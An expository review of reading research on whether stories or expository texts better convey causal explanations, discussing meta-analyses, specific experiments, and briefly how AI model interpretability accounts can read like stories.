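# Narrative and Expository Text in Understanding Causal Explanations

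## Stories, expository texts and causal explanations

Reading researchers sort most prose into two broad genres, narrative and expository. A narrative text, or story, follows characters who pursue goals through events linked by time and cause. An expository text informs, explains or argues about a topic, as essays, textbooks and manuals do. In their meta-analysis, *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) found that readers on average understand and remember stories better than expository texts.

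A causal explanation is an account of how something works or why it happened, and a writer can present one as a story or as expository text. The story form might help readers understand the explanation, make them feel that they understand it, or both. Researchers attribute much of the advantage of stories to the causal links between events, which they study by mapping the links in a text, and an explanation has to convey the same kind of links. But Dahlstrom (2014) points out in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* that a story's chain of causes and effects also makes its ending seem inevitable when many other things could have happened. The same uncertainty about stories now applies to artificial intelligence, because researchers publish step-by-step accounts of how an AI model arrived at an answer, and some of these read much like stories.

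### One cistern, three texts

A toilet cistern that refills itself has few parts, and nearly everyone has used one. Here is the common design, with a float on a lever, as exposition arranged by topic:

> Three parts control how a cistern refills. A float rests on the water, and a lever arm joins it to the inlet valve, which lets in fresh water. The valve is open when the float is low and shut when the float is at its upper position. Flushing empties the cistern.

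The same mechanism in order of time:

> Flushing empties the cistern. As the water level falls, the float falls with it. The falling float tilts the lever arm, and the arm pulls the inlet valve open. Fresh water runs in and lifts the float. When the float reaches its upper position, the arm presses the valve shut and the water stops.

And as a story about someone who has to repair it:

> Dana flushed the toilet at midnight, and at half past twelve the water was still running. She had to be up at five, so she lifted the lid of the tank. The flush had emptied the tank, the float had dropped, and the lever arm had pulled the inlet valve open, as it should. The tank had since refilled to the overflow pipe, but the float was still near the bottom because the arm had snagged on the tank wall. Dana freed the arm. The float rose, the arm pressed the valve shut, and the water stopped.

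The chronological version without Dana is a process account, which explains a mechanism step by step, with causes but no characters. Unlike the topical version, it presents events in order and states many of the causal connections between them explicitly. Two events are causally connected if, in the circumstances described, one would not have happened without the other. For example, if the float had not fallen, the arm would not have pulled the valve open. The topical version includes the same dependence only in a remark about when the valve is open and shut, so the reader has to work out the cycle. Dana's story keeps the order and the causes and adds a person, her goal, and an obstacle.

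A text can also list events in time order without any causal connection between them, as when a caretaker's log records a flush at 8:02, a dead light bulb at 8:10 and the post at 8:15.

The word "narrative" covers characters with goals, order in time, and dense causal connections. Dahlstrom calls causality, temporality and character a fairly standard definition, and Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, built their experimental materials on the same three features. This makes the research hard to apply, because if a story works better than a textbook passage, any of the three could be responsible. A plain account of a process already has order and causal connections, so the writer of an explanation would need to invent a character only if the benefit comes from having one.

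Researchers do not classify the process account consistently. Wolfe and Mienko (2007), in *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, follow the psychologist William Brewer's classification, in which narrative texts describe events through time, connected by a causal or thematic chain. This definition does not mention characters, and the cistern's process account nearly fits it. Yet when Wolfe and Mienko wrote a text of this kind, they classed it as expository. Despite its similar name, the "process narrative" that Freeman and colleagues used is a story, since it has a journalist looking into a drug on behalf of a sick friend.

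Wolfe and Mienko used three texts that correspond to the three cistern texts but explain the human circulatory system. In their story, a man named Alex builds a machine that shrinks him, a passing woman breathes him in, and he has to find his way out through her bloodstream. Their "sequential" text follows the blood once around the body. Their "topical" text has a paragraph each on the heart, the blood vessels and the blood. All three texts are 362 to 378 words long and contain the same basic facts.

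Even so, the texts match less closely than it sounds. Wolfe and Mienko counted 106 distinct concepts in the story, 91 in the sequential text and 89 in the topical one, and only 46 occurred in all three. They regard some mismatch as unavoidable, since a story needs a protagonist and a goal. They also concede that a reader could follow Alex's escape without taking in the names of the heart's chambers, so the anatomy is partly incidental to the plot. In Dana's story, nobody can follow why the water kept running without following what the lever arm does. Two "narrative versions" of an explanation can therefore differ completely in whether following the plot requires understanding the explanation.

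Outside the laboratory, texts often mix narrative and exposition. In *Cognitive perspectives on the role of genre in reading comprehension*, McCarthy, van de Ven and colleagues treat a genre as a cluster of texts with similar purpose, content, structure and style. Some texts sit near the centre of a cluster and others in the blurry region between clusters. They consider the split between narrative and expository convenient for research but too simple as a description. Even educational texts, which might be expected to be purely expository, often contain narrative elements. In *Narrative Elements in Expository Texts*, Sangers, Evers-Vermeul and colleagues (2021) found particular events, experiencing characters or characters' inner lives in 45% of 999 Dutch educational texts. In history texts, the people and events were often the material to be learned. In biology and geography, publishers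 added fictitious characters to make the material more concrete, which is roughly the purpose Dana serves in the bathroom example.

### What counts as understanding

Psychologists of reading usually separate three levels of understanding a text, and a reader can reach one without reaching the next. The surface code is the exact wording, which Graesser and Zwaan note that readers usually keep only for the clause they are processing. The textbase holds the ideas the text states, without their exact wording, along with a few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model is the reader's mental representation of what the text describes, such as a cistern with its float and arm, rather than of the sentences about it. By the late 1990s, many researchers equated successful comprehension with building a coherent situation model, according to Zwaan and Radvansky (1998).

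Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference between a textbase and a situation model with two sentences about the heart. Blood flows from the upper chambers to the lower ones through openings in the walls between them, and these openings are called "valves" because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase can repeat this by rote and report that the passage was about valves. To build a situation model, the reader has to recall the layout of the chambers, from memory or from earlier in the text, and fit the valves into it. Kintsch and Rawson argue that a reader who doesn't do this cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works and has not really understood the passage.

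Which level an experiment reaches depends on the test. With the cistern, the usual options look like this:

| Test | Example | What a good answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Write down everything you remember. | Mainly the textbase |
| Question on a stated fact | What joins the float to the inlet valve? | One idea from the textbase |
| Inference question | The float cracks and fills with water. What happens after the next flush? | A situation model that the reader can run forward |
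| Problem on a new case | A cattle trough with a float valve overflows every night. What would you check? | A situation model that carries over to another device |

Published tests follow the same pattern. The test in *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts* included 27 true-or-false statements that students could judge from a single sentence, for instance that hydrogen is a greenhouse gas. Another 32 required them to combine several sentences, for instance that sand can reflect the sun's rays. The "inference items" in *When illustrations mislead* also require readers to apply what they learned to new problems. Tests with the same label can therefore differ in difficulty.

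The match between test and level is never perfect. Free recall is open to reconstruction: someone who has grasped the mechanism can rebuild a sentence that they have forgotten. Wolfe and Mienko separate memory, which they measured by free recall, from learning, meaning a change in what the reader knows about the subject. They gave the same 17 questions before and after reading and scored the gain as a share of the gain still possible:

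learning = (score after − score before) / (40 − score before)

The maximum was 40, so a student who went from 10 to 25 gained 15 of a possible 30 points and scored 0.5. This is a sensible way to allow for what students already knew. But many of the questions are about names and numbers, such as the chambers of the heart, and a student could improve on those without understanding much about how circulation works.

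Asking both groups the same question can also bias a comparison of genres. Readers of the process account have to work out what happens when the lever arm snags on the tank wall, while readers of Dana's story only have to remember it. A question about the snag therefore tests a situation model in the first group and a textbase in the second, and an experimenter who overlooks this will credit the story with more understanding than it produced.

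None of these tests measures the sense of understanding, the feeling of having understood. Researchers measure that by asking people to rate it, and the ratings can differ from the test scores. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things such as zips and can openers work. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They rated their understanding lower after writing than before, a result called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people overrated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films.

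The result for film plots suggests one way a story about a mechanism could mislead. People seem to be fairly good judges of whether they can retell a plot. A reader of Dana's story may correctly judge that they could retell it, but mistake this for knowing how the valve works. This is a conjecture, but *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may similarly mistake knowing how to operate a device, such as how to flush a toilet, for knowing how its parts produce what it does.

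Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that a plausible and satisfying explanation can leave scientists with little motive to look deeper. They also argue that the illusion of understanding can be strong even when scientists know the explanation is incomplete.

### Explanations of AI models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text (the prompt) and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so, it computes many unlabeled intermediate numbers, called its internal activity. Researchers search this activity for features, which are patterns they treat as standing for one concept, such as a particular city. An attribution graph is a diagram of features and their estimated causal influences on one another for a single prompt. To check the graph, researchers run intervention experiments, in which they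 change part of the internal activity and observe the effect on the output. A researcher who describes such a graph from prompt to answer is giving a process account, which a few verbs like "wants" and "decides" are enough to turn into a story.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) distinguishes two standards for such explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, someone might say that a cistern stops filling because the water in the full tank pushes back against the water coming in. This explanation is short and causal and would satisfy many people, but it doesn't fit Dana's cistern, where the water kept running even though the tank was full.

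## Meta-analyses of memory and comprehension

Some experiments have found that people remember or understand stories better than expository texts, others have found the opposite, and a few have found no difference. To estimate the average difference, Mar and colleagues did a meta-analysis, statistically pooling the results of many studies. They searched three databases for articles in English, screened 689 papers and asked for unpublished work on academic mailing lists. They found usable data in 37 articles.

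Mar and colleagues included only experiments that used proper random assignment and counterbalancing, studied people without reading disorders or similar conditions, and tested both genres in the same way. They rejected experiments in which people read the two genres on different days, since something else might have changed in between. They also rejected tasks unlike leisure reading, such as reading aloud. They did not require the two texts to cover the same content, and for most of the comparisons nobody had tried to match it.

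The 37 articles contain 150 comparisons from 78 samples, with 33,078 participants in total. About three quarters of the participants come from a single article on how a reading test works for students with limited English. When results differ as much as these do, the kind of model Mar and colleagues used gives a huge study only slightly more weight than a medium-sized one, so the total is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

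One study can also supply many comparisons. An experiment with younger and older adults, for instance, contributed 16 of the 150, and they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. Mar and colleagues used a three-level model to allow for this, which treats each result as a sum:

measured effect = overall average + deviation of the study + deviation of the comparison within its study + sampling error

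### A difference of 0.55

The overall average effect favoured stories, with a Hedges' g of 0.55 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.79). Hedges' g is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

If scores on an expository text average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of g = 0.55 means that scores on a story average 11 points higher, at 71. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen story reader will outscore a randomly chosen exposition reader about 65 times in 100. A teacher would notice a difference of this size over a class, but it is a poor guide to any one pupil's score.

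The average conceals some variation between types of study:

| Comparisons | Studies | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Memory | 14 | 57 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Comprehension | 29 | 93 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Adults (17 and over) | 19 | 77 | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.77 |
| Younger readers | 18 | 73 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1.01 |
| Content not matched | 29 | 108 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
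| Content matched | 8 | 42 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |
| Delayed test | 4 | 14 | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 |

The estimated advantage of stories was larger for memory than for comprehension, for younger readers than for adults, and for spoken tests (0.92) than for written ones (0.49). None of these differences was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. For age, the two estimates differ by 0.23, and each has a standard error of 0.17. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.24, and a difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. Mar and colleagues suspect that some of the differences would have been significant with more studies.

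### One average for very different results

By the I-squared statistic, an estimated 98% of the variation among the 150 results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Most of this variation was between studies, so something about the texts, the readers or the tests matters a great deal. None of the characteristics that Mar and colleagues checked explains it.

The interval from 0.31 to 0.79 describes the uncertainty about the average, not the spread of results across studies. Multiplying the standard error of the average, 0.12, by the square root of the number of studies, 37, gives a rough standard deviation of 0.73 for the studies' results. If those results are normally distributed around 0.55, nearly a quarter of studies would favour the exposition. This is consistent with the raw figures, in which the exposition had the higher mean score in about a quarter of the 150 comparisons.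 The average of 0.55 is therefore a reasonable summary of the literature, but it doesn't reliably predict the result for any particular pair of texts.

The average is fairly stable. Mar and colleagues recalculated it 37 times, leaving out a different study each time, and it stayed between 0.48 and 0.59. It stayed in that range even though three comparisons, all from one study of reading in Greek, have effects above 3, which is enormous for this type of research.

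### Missing studies and missing delays

Researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, and this can inflate a meta-analysis's estimate of an effect. Small studies are imprecise, so some should overestimate the true effect by a lot and others should underestimate it by a lot. If the low estimates go unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects on average than the big ones, which is a recognisable sign of this bias.

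Mar and colleagues used Egger's test and found that less precise results tended to show a larger advantage for stories. The measured advantage rose by about 0.27 for every 0.1 increase in a result's standard error. The pattern was clear for memory, with a slope of 2.91 (interval 0.53 to 5.29), but for comprehension the slope was 1.62 and the interval included zero (−1.56 to 4.81).

Mar and colleagues conclude that the signs of bias come mainly from the memory studies and that the memory advantage needs further investigation. They also note that Egger's test can wrongly indicate bias when studies vary as much as these do. Both points are fair, but the interval for the comprehension slope is wide enough to easily include the slope found for memory, so bias in the comprehension studies can't be ruled out. The memory estimate of 0.72 is still less secure than the smaller estimate for comprehension.

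Two unpublished studies in their data supplied six comparisons, and the expository text had the higher mean in all six. This may be a sign that results favoring exposition are less likely to be published. However, the same researcher worked on both studies, and at least one of them used science texts, so the material could explain the result just as well.

This meta-analysis also provides little evidence about lasting effects, because nearly all of its results come from tests given shortly after reading. Only four studies tested people after a delay, and their interval, from −0.31 to 1.36, is compatible with a large lasting benefit, no benefit, or a modest disadvantage.

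### Inference questions

Clinton, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, restricted their meta-analysis to inferences, which come closer to testing the situation model than questions on stated facts do. In some of the studies, participants answered questions after reading. In others, they thought aloud as they read, and the researchers counted the valid inferences. In one of the paper's examples of a bridging inference, readers learn that Katie poured water on the bonfire and that the fire went out, and they have to supply the fact that water extinguishes fire.

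Across 19 studies with 1,714 participants and 38 effect sizes, stories again had the advantage (g = 0.36, interval 0.07 to 0.66). By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen story reader would outscore a randomly chosen exposition reader about 60% of the time. I-squared was 97%, and Egger's test showed no sign of publication bias. The advantage did not detectably depend on whether researchers measured inferences during or after reading, whether the readers were children or adults, or whether the texts had similar readability scores.

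Mar and colleagues find the agreement between Clinton and colleagues' results and their own comprehension estimate highly encouraging, partly because the two teams worked independently. But at least four articles appear in both meta-analyses, so the evidence is not fully independent. For one of these, a study of 250 older adults, Mar and colleagues list higher comprehension scores for the exposition, while Clinton and colleagues list an advantage of 0.81 for the story. The two teams may have used different questions from the same test, since Clinton and colleagues counted only inferences.

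Some of the figures in Clinton and colleagues also need care. A study of nine children contributed effects of 12.11 and 8.74, which are hard to believe. For two other studies, the sign of the effect contradicts the result the study describes. One of these sign errors would raise the average and the other would lower it, so they may roughly cancel out. But the lower end of the interval is only 0.07, so a small change could push it below zero.

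### Different texts on different topics

Most of these studies compared texts that differ in far more than genre. In one study that Clinton and colleagues included, third-graders read "Johnny and the Squirrel" and a passage about dinosaurs. In another, fourth-graders read two stories, "Moving" and "Orlando", and two expository texts, "Heat" and "Needs of Plants". If children do better on the squirrel story than on the dinosaur passage, the story form may have helped them, but they may also have known more about squirrels, met fewer new words, or had easier questions. The measured difference combines all these influences, and the experiment cannot separate them.

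Pooling studies averages out errors that vary in direction, such as an unusually dull story in one study and an unusually dull essay in another. But stories are usually about people and their troubles, while expositions usually introduce something new. This difference favours stories in study after study, so adding more studies only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of genre and content.

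Researchers sometimes try to make the texts equally difficult, usually with a readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid, which uses average sentence and word length. Such a formula would therefore rate "The spin of the charge sets the sign of the field" as easy. In *Children's Comprehension of Narrative and Expository Texts*, Hannon (2022) objects that many genre comparisons don't match texts on important characteristics such as difficulty and cohesion. Hannon ran six children's texts through Coh-Metrix, a program that measures many properties of a text, and compared the genres on 17 of those properties. The texts also had equal numbers of factual and inferential questions. This approach is much better than a readability formula, but it doesn't remove differences in topic.

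In Mar and colleagues' meta-analysis, the eight studies that tried to match content had an average effect of 0.57, almost the same as the 0.55 for the rest. Mar and colleagues suggest that critics might therefore view the unmatched studies more favorably. However, the estimate for the matched studies is too imprecise to support this well. Its interval runs from −0.13 to 1.27, from a slight advantage for exposition to a story advantage more than twice the overall average, so the true averages of the two groups could be far apart. Mar and colleagues note that only 28% of the effect sizes come from studies that controlled content, and they call for more such studies.

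Clinton and colleagues, however, included four studies that kept either the whole text or its critical sentences identical, and three of these favoured exposition. This evidence is thin because two of the three, both from a 1994 article by Rolf Zwaan, changed only whether readers believed they were reading a news story or literary fiction, and McCarthy and colleagues mention that a later study failed to replicate the effect.

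Unmatched comparisons can be defended because stories normally have familiar topics and plain vocabulary. These studies show that people get more out of typical stories than typical expositions. But someone who has to explain a cistern already has a topic, and must choose between a narrative and an expository account of the same valve. An average over texts on different topics, such as squirrels and dinosaurs, is little help with that choice.

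### Familiarity, knowledge and emotion

Most theories attribute the story advantage to some kind of familiarity. Mar and colleagues describe how stories resemble everyday life, in which people pursue goals, meet obstacles and have feelings about the outcome. Expository texts have many structures and often lack words such as "because" that show how ideas connect. Children also hear stories before they can talk, but typically start reading essays at around eight or nine.

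Prior knowledge is a more specific version of this idea. When friends leave a character out of a party, the writer doesn't have to say that the character is hurt, because any reader can infer it. Few readers can infer the link between a snagged lever arm and an open valve as easily.

Emotion might matter as well. People remember emotional events better than neutral ones, and Mar and colleagues argue that expositions can hardly stir feelings as much as stories do. They cite experiments in which readers recalled the emotional parts of a story better than its neutral parts. These experiments support the link between emotion and memory, but they didn't compare stories with expositions, so they don't show that emotion produces the difference between genres. Mar and colleagues stress that several of these factors could be at work at once.

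The meta-analyses test the theories only weakly. If early exposure to stories is important, stories should help children more than adults, who have had years of practice with expository text. The average advantages of 0.67 for children and 0.44 for adults fit this prediction, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence fits the prior-knowledge theory slightly less well. That theory implies that stories should help most with inferences that draw on what the reader already knows, and less with inferences that connect two parts of the text. In the 11 studies where Clinton and colleagues could check this, the estimated story advantage was smaller for knowledge-based inferences. The difference was far from significant, though, and they warn that they may have had too few studies to detect an effect.

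According to the prior-knowledge theory, readers do well with stories because they already know about parties and friendships. If so, putting Dana next to the cistern will not help much, since she adds nothing to what readers know about valves. Mar and colleagues leave open which aspects of a story matter and ask for research on them. They also warn that their result is not a reason to force all information into narrative form, especially information that writers don't normally present that way.

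### Later reviews

Soares, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), in *Narrating science*, reviewed 36 studies in which students learned science from narrative texts, 20 of which had a comparison text. On immediate tests, some studies favoured the narrative, some the exposition, and some neither. Delayed tests mostly favoured the narrative, as did interventions that ran for weeks.

This adds some evidence on delay, for which Mar and colleagues had only four studies. But Soares and colleagues did not calculate a pooled average, and they describe their search as flexible rather than exhaustive. The longer interventions are also hard to interpret because some included field trips, journals or hands-on experiments, any of which could have helped students learn. Soares and colleagues call the evidence encouraging but acknowledge that a clear pattern is difficult to find.

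A Dutch review, *Effecten van narrativiteit in educatieve teksten* (2019), checked the experimental texts for the particular events, characters and inner lives that Sangers and colleagues later counted in schoolbooks. The stories nearly always had all three elements, so the experiments cannot show which one matters. The expository versions had some of the elements too, so the comparisons may also understate the effect of narrative. The review found no consistent pattern in the results and concluded that the data do not allow strong conclusions.

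According to McCarthy and colleagues, Nina Sangers found in a doctoral thesis, *Vivid educational texts* (2022), that many studies reporting genre effects had compared texts with different content. Sangers identified only seven studies in which the narrative and expository texts had similar content. Those seven gave mixed results for recall and comprehension, and no narrative element or combination of elements was associated with better scores. Only one of the seven, Wolfe and Mienko's experiment on the circulatory system, is among the 37 articles that Mar and colleagues pooled.

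## Experiments that put the same facts into a story and an exposition

Wolfe and Mienko's experiment comes closest to the choice facing someone who has to explain a cistern. It uses a story, a topical exposition and a process account (the "sequential" text), which makes it possible to separate the effect of time order from the effect of a character. Wolfe and Mienko randomly gave each of 90 undergraduates one of the three texts. The students took the 17-question test on the heart and circulation, then studied their text for five minutes as they would for an exam. After about three minutes of maths problems, they typed everything they remembered and took the test again.

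| Average result | Story | Sequential text | Topical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score before reading (out of 40) | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Test score after reading | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Learning (share of the possible gain) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Share of the text's concepts recalled | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Share of the 46 common concepts recalled | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

None of the differences between the texts is statistically significant. Students learned something from all three, whereas people in an earlier study who took the same test twice without reading anything in between had an average learning score of 0.01.

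With only 30 students per group, a tie doesn't show that the texts are equally good. Soares and colleagues report a difference between the story and the two expositions of d = −0.13 for learning and 0.27 for recall, where positive values favour the story. (Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.) With 30 students reading the story and 60 reading an exposition, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.44 either way. For learning, the interval excludes an advantage as large as the pooled comprehension estimate of 0.48. For recall, it includes anything from a small disadvantage for the story to a sizeable advantage.

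The test also limits how much any of these texts could raise a student's score. About 14 of the 40 points are for facts that appear in none of them, such as the names of the two large veins that return blood to the heart and the number of oxygen molecules that haemoglobin can carry.

Only a few points on the test concern gas exchange, the part of the physiology on which the plot depends. Alex escapes by letting go of an oxygen molecule in a capillary, grabbing a carbon dioxide molecule and riding it back to the lungs. Readers who miss this exchange can't follow the escape. Wolfe and Mienko report only total scores, so we can't tell from their results whether story readers did better on the facts needed to follow the plot.

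### What the reader already knows

The averages conceal a difference between students who knew little about circulation and students who knew more. Wolfe and Mienko expected people to learn most from a text when they already know a moderate amount about its subject. With too little knowledge, they have nothing to connect the new facts to, and with too much, they may skim. To test this, Wolfe and Mienko fitted a curve for each text, with k as the score before reading:

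story: learning = 0.21 + 0.0144k − 0.00164k²

sequential text: learning = 0.11 + 0.0406k − 0.0019k²

(The article prints both squared terms ten times too large. The values here reproduce the peaks and averages that it reports.)

Learning from the story peaks at a prior knowledge score of about 4.4 points out of 40, and learning from the sequential text peaks at about 10.8. A student who starts with 11 points should have a learning score of about 0.17 with the story and 0.33 with the sequential text, while a student who starts with none should score about 0.21 with the story and 0.11 with the sequential text. The two curves cross at about 4 points. For the topical text, learning had no clear relationship with prior knowledge.

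Wolfe and Mienko conclude that students with less knowledge learned best from the story and students with more learned best from the sequential text. The claim about students with more knowledge is better supported. The statistical tests show that the curves for the two texts peak at different levels of knowledge, but they don't establish that beginners learn more from a story than from an exposition. At the story's peak, the curves predict almost identical scores, 0.24 and 0.25. The story is clearly ahead only among students who knew almost nothing, and Wolfe and Mienko didn't test the difference there.

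Recall showed a similar split. Students who knew more about circulation remembered more of the expositions, with a correlation of 0.68 for the sequential text and 0.43 for the topical one. For the story, the correlation was only 0.12. The pattern was the same when Wolfe and Mienko counted only the 46 concepts common to all three texts.

Their explanation is that an exposition prompts readers to connect its content with what they know, while a story prompts them to keep track of its events. A student who knows the heart's anatomy can use that knowledge to make sense of the sequential text, but doesn't need it to follow the story about Alex.

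The fall at the top of each curve may occur simply because some students already know everything in the text. They can't learn from it, so their learning score is zero even though they still have room to improve on the test. But this doesn't explain why the fall begins so much earlier with the story, since the texts contain the same basic facts.

Earlier research on stories about football and baseball games found that readers who knew the sport remembered more, which at first seems to contradict the result for Alex. Wolfe and Mienko point out that in a story about a game, the facts about the sport are also the events. Alex's adventure is more artificial, since circulation can be explained without a story about a shrunken man.

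### Remembering the story instead of the science

Wolfe and Mienko also scored recall by sentence. Students recalled the gist of 51% of the story's sentences and 36% of each exposition's, a significant difference. But they recalled no more of the shared concepts from the story than from the expositions, so the extra sentences were presumably about Alex and his predicament.

Wolfe and Woodwyk (2010) found the same pattern more clearly in a later experiment with undergraduates. As Soares and colleagues summarise it, story readers remembered more of their text as a whole (d = 0.57), but exposition readers remembered more of the content that appeared in both texts (d = 0.77). Story readers also had a stronger textbase, but it had weakened by the delayed test. Exposition readers had a marginally stronger situation model, which did not weaken.

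These results suggest that free recall can mislead when it is used to compare stories with expositions. A story adds characters, a setting and a goal, which are all easy to remember, and a score that counts every recalled idea includes them. If the text is meant to help readers understand a valve, the score should count only what they remember about the valve.

Schoolchildren show the same tendency. In a 1993 study by Maria and Junge, fifth-graders wrote much longer recalls after a narrative than after an exposition (d = 1.07), but the longer recalls contained hardly more science (d = 0.20). In a 1994 study, Jetton read the same text to two groups of second-graders, introducing it to one group as a story and to the other as a book of information. Both groups concentrated on the story elements.

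*Exploring the Differences between College Students’ Think-Aloud Responses* (2020) compares the comments that students made aloud while reading narrative and expository texts. Students produced more associations, remarks about their own understanding and connections between parts of the text when they read exposition, and more predictions and valid elaborations when they read narrative. This fits Wolfe and Mienko's account fairly well. For example, a reader of Dana's story might wonder whether Dana will get any sleep, while a reader of the topical text might notice that they've lost track of what the lever does.

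Researchers call interesting but irrelevant material in a lesson "seductive details", because it can draw attention away from what the reader is supposed to learn. If Dana's neighbour had set off a burglar alarm while the tank was open, most readers would remember the alarm but learn nothing from it about the float. When a reader has five minutes to study, each such detail leaves less time for the mechanism.

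Characters and plots aren't automatically seductive details, though. In the research that Soares and colleagues review, the harm seems to depend on how closely the interesting material is tied to the topic. When the arm snags on the tank wall in Dana's story, it adds drama, but it also shows one way the valve can fail.

### Longer texts and younger readers

Length alone evidently doesn't give narrative an advantage. Alex's adventure takes a couple of minutes to read, but Cunningham and Gall (1990) tested textbook-style passages of 44 pages for the narrative and 41 for the exposition. Wolfe and Mienko report that students improved by about the same amount from the first test to the second with each.

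Alvermann, Hynd and Qian (1995) used texts about science that conflicts with common sense. This time, ninth-graders who read the exposition did better than those who read the story on short-answer questions about the text and on questions that required them to apply the concept. Soares and colleagues calculated that both differences were large (0.88 and 0.90). The two groups did about equally well on true-or-false questions.

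Younger children might still gain more from a story. For *Children's Comprehension and Local-to-Global Recall of Narrative and Expository Texts*, Romero, Paris and Brem (2005) wrote four short books for fourth-graders, a story and an exposition on each of two topics, protecting mountain gorillas and rescuing seabirds from oil spills. The books had 449 to 468 words each and the same readability score. Each of 32 children read a story on one topic and an exposition on the other.

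The children answered two factual questions after each page, with the page covered, and did about equally well on both genres. After the last page, an experimenter asked them to retell the book to an imaginary classmate, and they did clearly better with the stories (p < 0.001). Romero and colleagues conclude that a plot helps children build an overall representation of a text, even when they understand the individual pages of both genres equally well.

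The conclusion is plausible, but the retelling score favours the story. It covers the main idea, the details, the organisation and the feelings that the book aroused, and a story makes several of these easier to supply. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of the page questions treated the ten questions, rather than the 32 children, as its sample, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

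### Stories of scientific discovery

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a different type of story, the discovery narrative, in which scientists try to find something out, run into trouble and eventually succeed. Diana Arya and Andrew Maul published an experiment with such stories in 2012 and described how they made the texts in *Why Sociocultural Context Matters in the Science of Reading* (2021). One story follows Marie Curie's work on radioactive substances and the other Galileo's observations with the telescope. Both draw on the scientists' own writings. Each has an expository counterpart with similar pictures, the same booklet format and the same conversational tone, and a panel of experts checked the match.

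Arya's dissertation, *Discovery stories in the science classroom*, describes an experiment with 209 middle-school students in nine classrooms. Each student read a discovery story on one topic, either the telescope or radioactivity, and an exposition on the other. Soares and colleagues calculated for the 2012 article that the story's advantage soon after reading was 0.43 for the telescope and 0.17 for radioactivity. On the delayed test, the advantage across both topics was 0.95, which is very large for a change in how a text presents its content.

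According to the dissertation, the benefit was greatest for students who knew little about the topic and for Latino and African-American students from poorer backgrounds. The result for students who knew little agrees with the direction of Wolfe and Mienko's curves, even though their story was a fantasy and their readers were undergraduates. Eighth-graders, however, gained nothing from the radioactivity story.

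A discovery narrative contains more information than its expository counterpart. The exposition presents what scientists know about radioactive elements, and the story adds what Curie didn't know and what she did to find out. Arya and Maul note that the stories were slightly longer for this reason. The additions are relevant to the science, because a reader who learns how Curie separated a new element from the ore has another way to remember what the element is. Some of the story's advantage could therefore come from its fuller explanation, and an exposition that described the same experiments in order might produce that part of the advantage too.

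Students' comments partly support this reading. Arya and Maul interviewed 24 middle-school students, most of whom had read one text of each kind, and 18 preferred the discovery story. Only half of those 18 mentioned the story itself. Many liked planets or thought radioactivity was cool. One sixth-grader said he hadn't known how the scientists got their answer, and then correctly described them heating the material and breaking it down, so what he recalled of the plot was also the scientific procedure.

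### Delay and age

The discovery stories had their largest advantage on the delayed test, and several other experiments have a similar pattern. Negrete and Lartigue (2010) found that undergraduates did better with an exposition at first and with a narrative later. Maria and Johnson (1989) found no significant difference between the genres immediately, but an advantage for the story on later application questions. Hong and Lin-Siegler (2012) gave tenth-graders stories about the struggles of famous scientists, and the benefit appeared only after a delay. Hadzigeorgiou and colleagues (2012) found large benefits both times with ninth-graders. Soares and colleagues supply the effect sizes (positive figures favour the story):

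| Experiment and measure | Readers | Soon after reading | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria and Johnson, application | Grade 5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Maria and Johnson, application | Grade 7 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Curie and Galileo stories, learning | Grades 7 and 8 | 0.17 and 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Hong and Lin-Siegler, learning | Grade 10 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Hadzigeorgiou and colleagues, learning | Grade 9 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
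| Wolfe and Woodwyk, textbase | Undergraduates | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The advantage grows in four of the six rows and shrinks in two. Wolfe and Mienko predicted that it would shrink. They reasoned that readers attach the facts in a story to its plot, as minor details, and might forget them sooner than facts they have connected to their own knowledge. They didn't test anyone after a delay, but the result of Wolfe and Woodwyk's experiment fits their prediction.

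Discovery stories might improve scores on a later test by leading students to keep reading and talking about the topic, even if they remember the original text no better. A girl whom Arya and Maul interviewed had looked up Marie Curie when she got home, and had talked to her doctor about radiation while having a cast removed. If this is how discovery stories work, they are useful in school, where students have time to follow up an interest, but less useful to someone who reads an explanation once to deal with an immediate problem, such as an overflowing cistern.

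Readers' age explains less of the variation in results than one might expect. Browning and Hohenstein (2015) found a large advantage for narrative in grades 1 to 3 (d = 1.06), but Cervetti and colleagues (2009) found a moderate advantage for exposition in grades 3 and 4 (d = 0.47), although it was significant for only one of their topics. Results for undergraduates are just as inconsistent.

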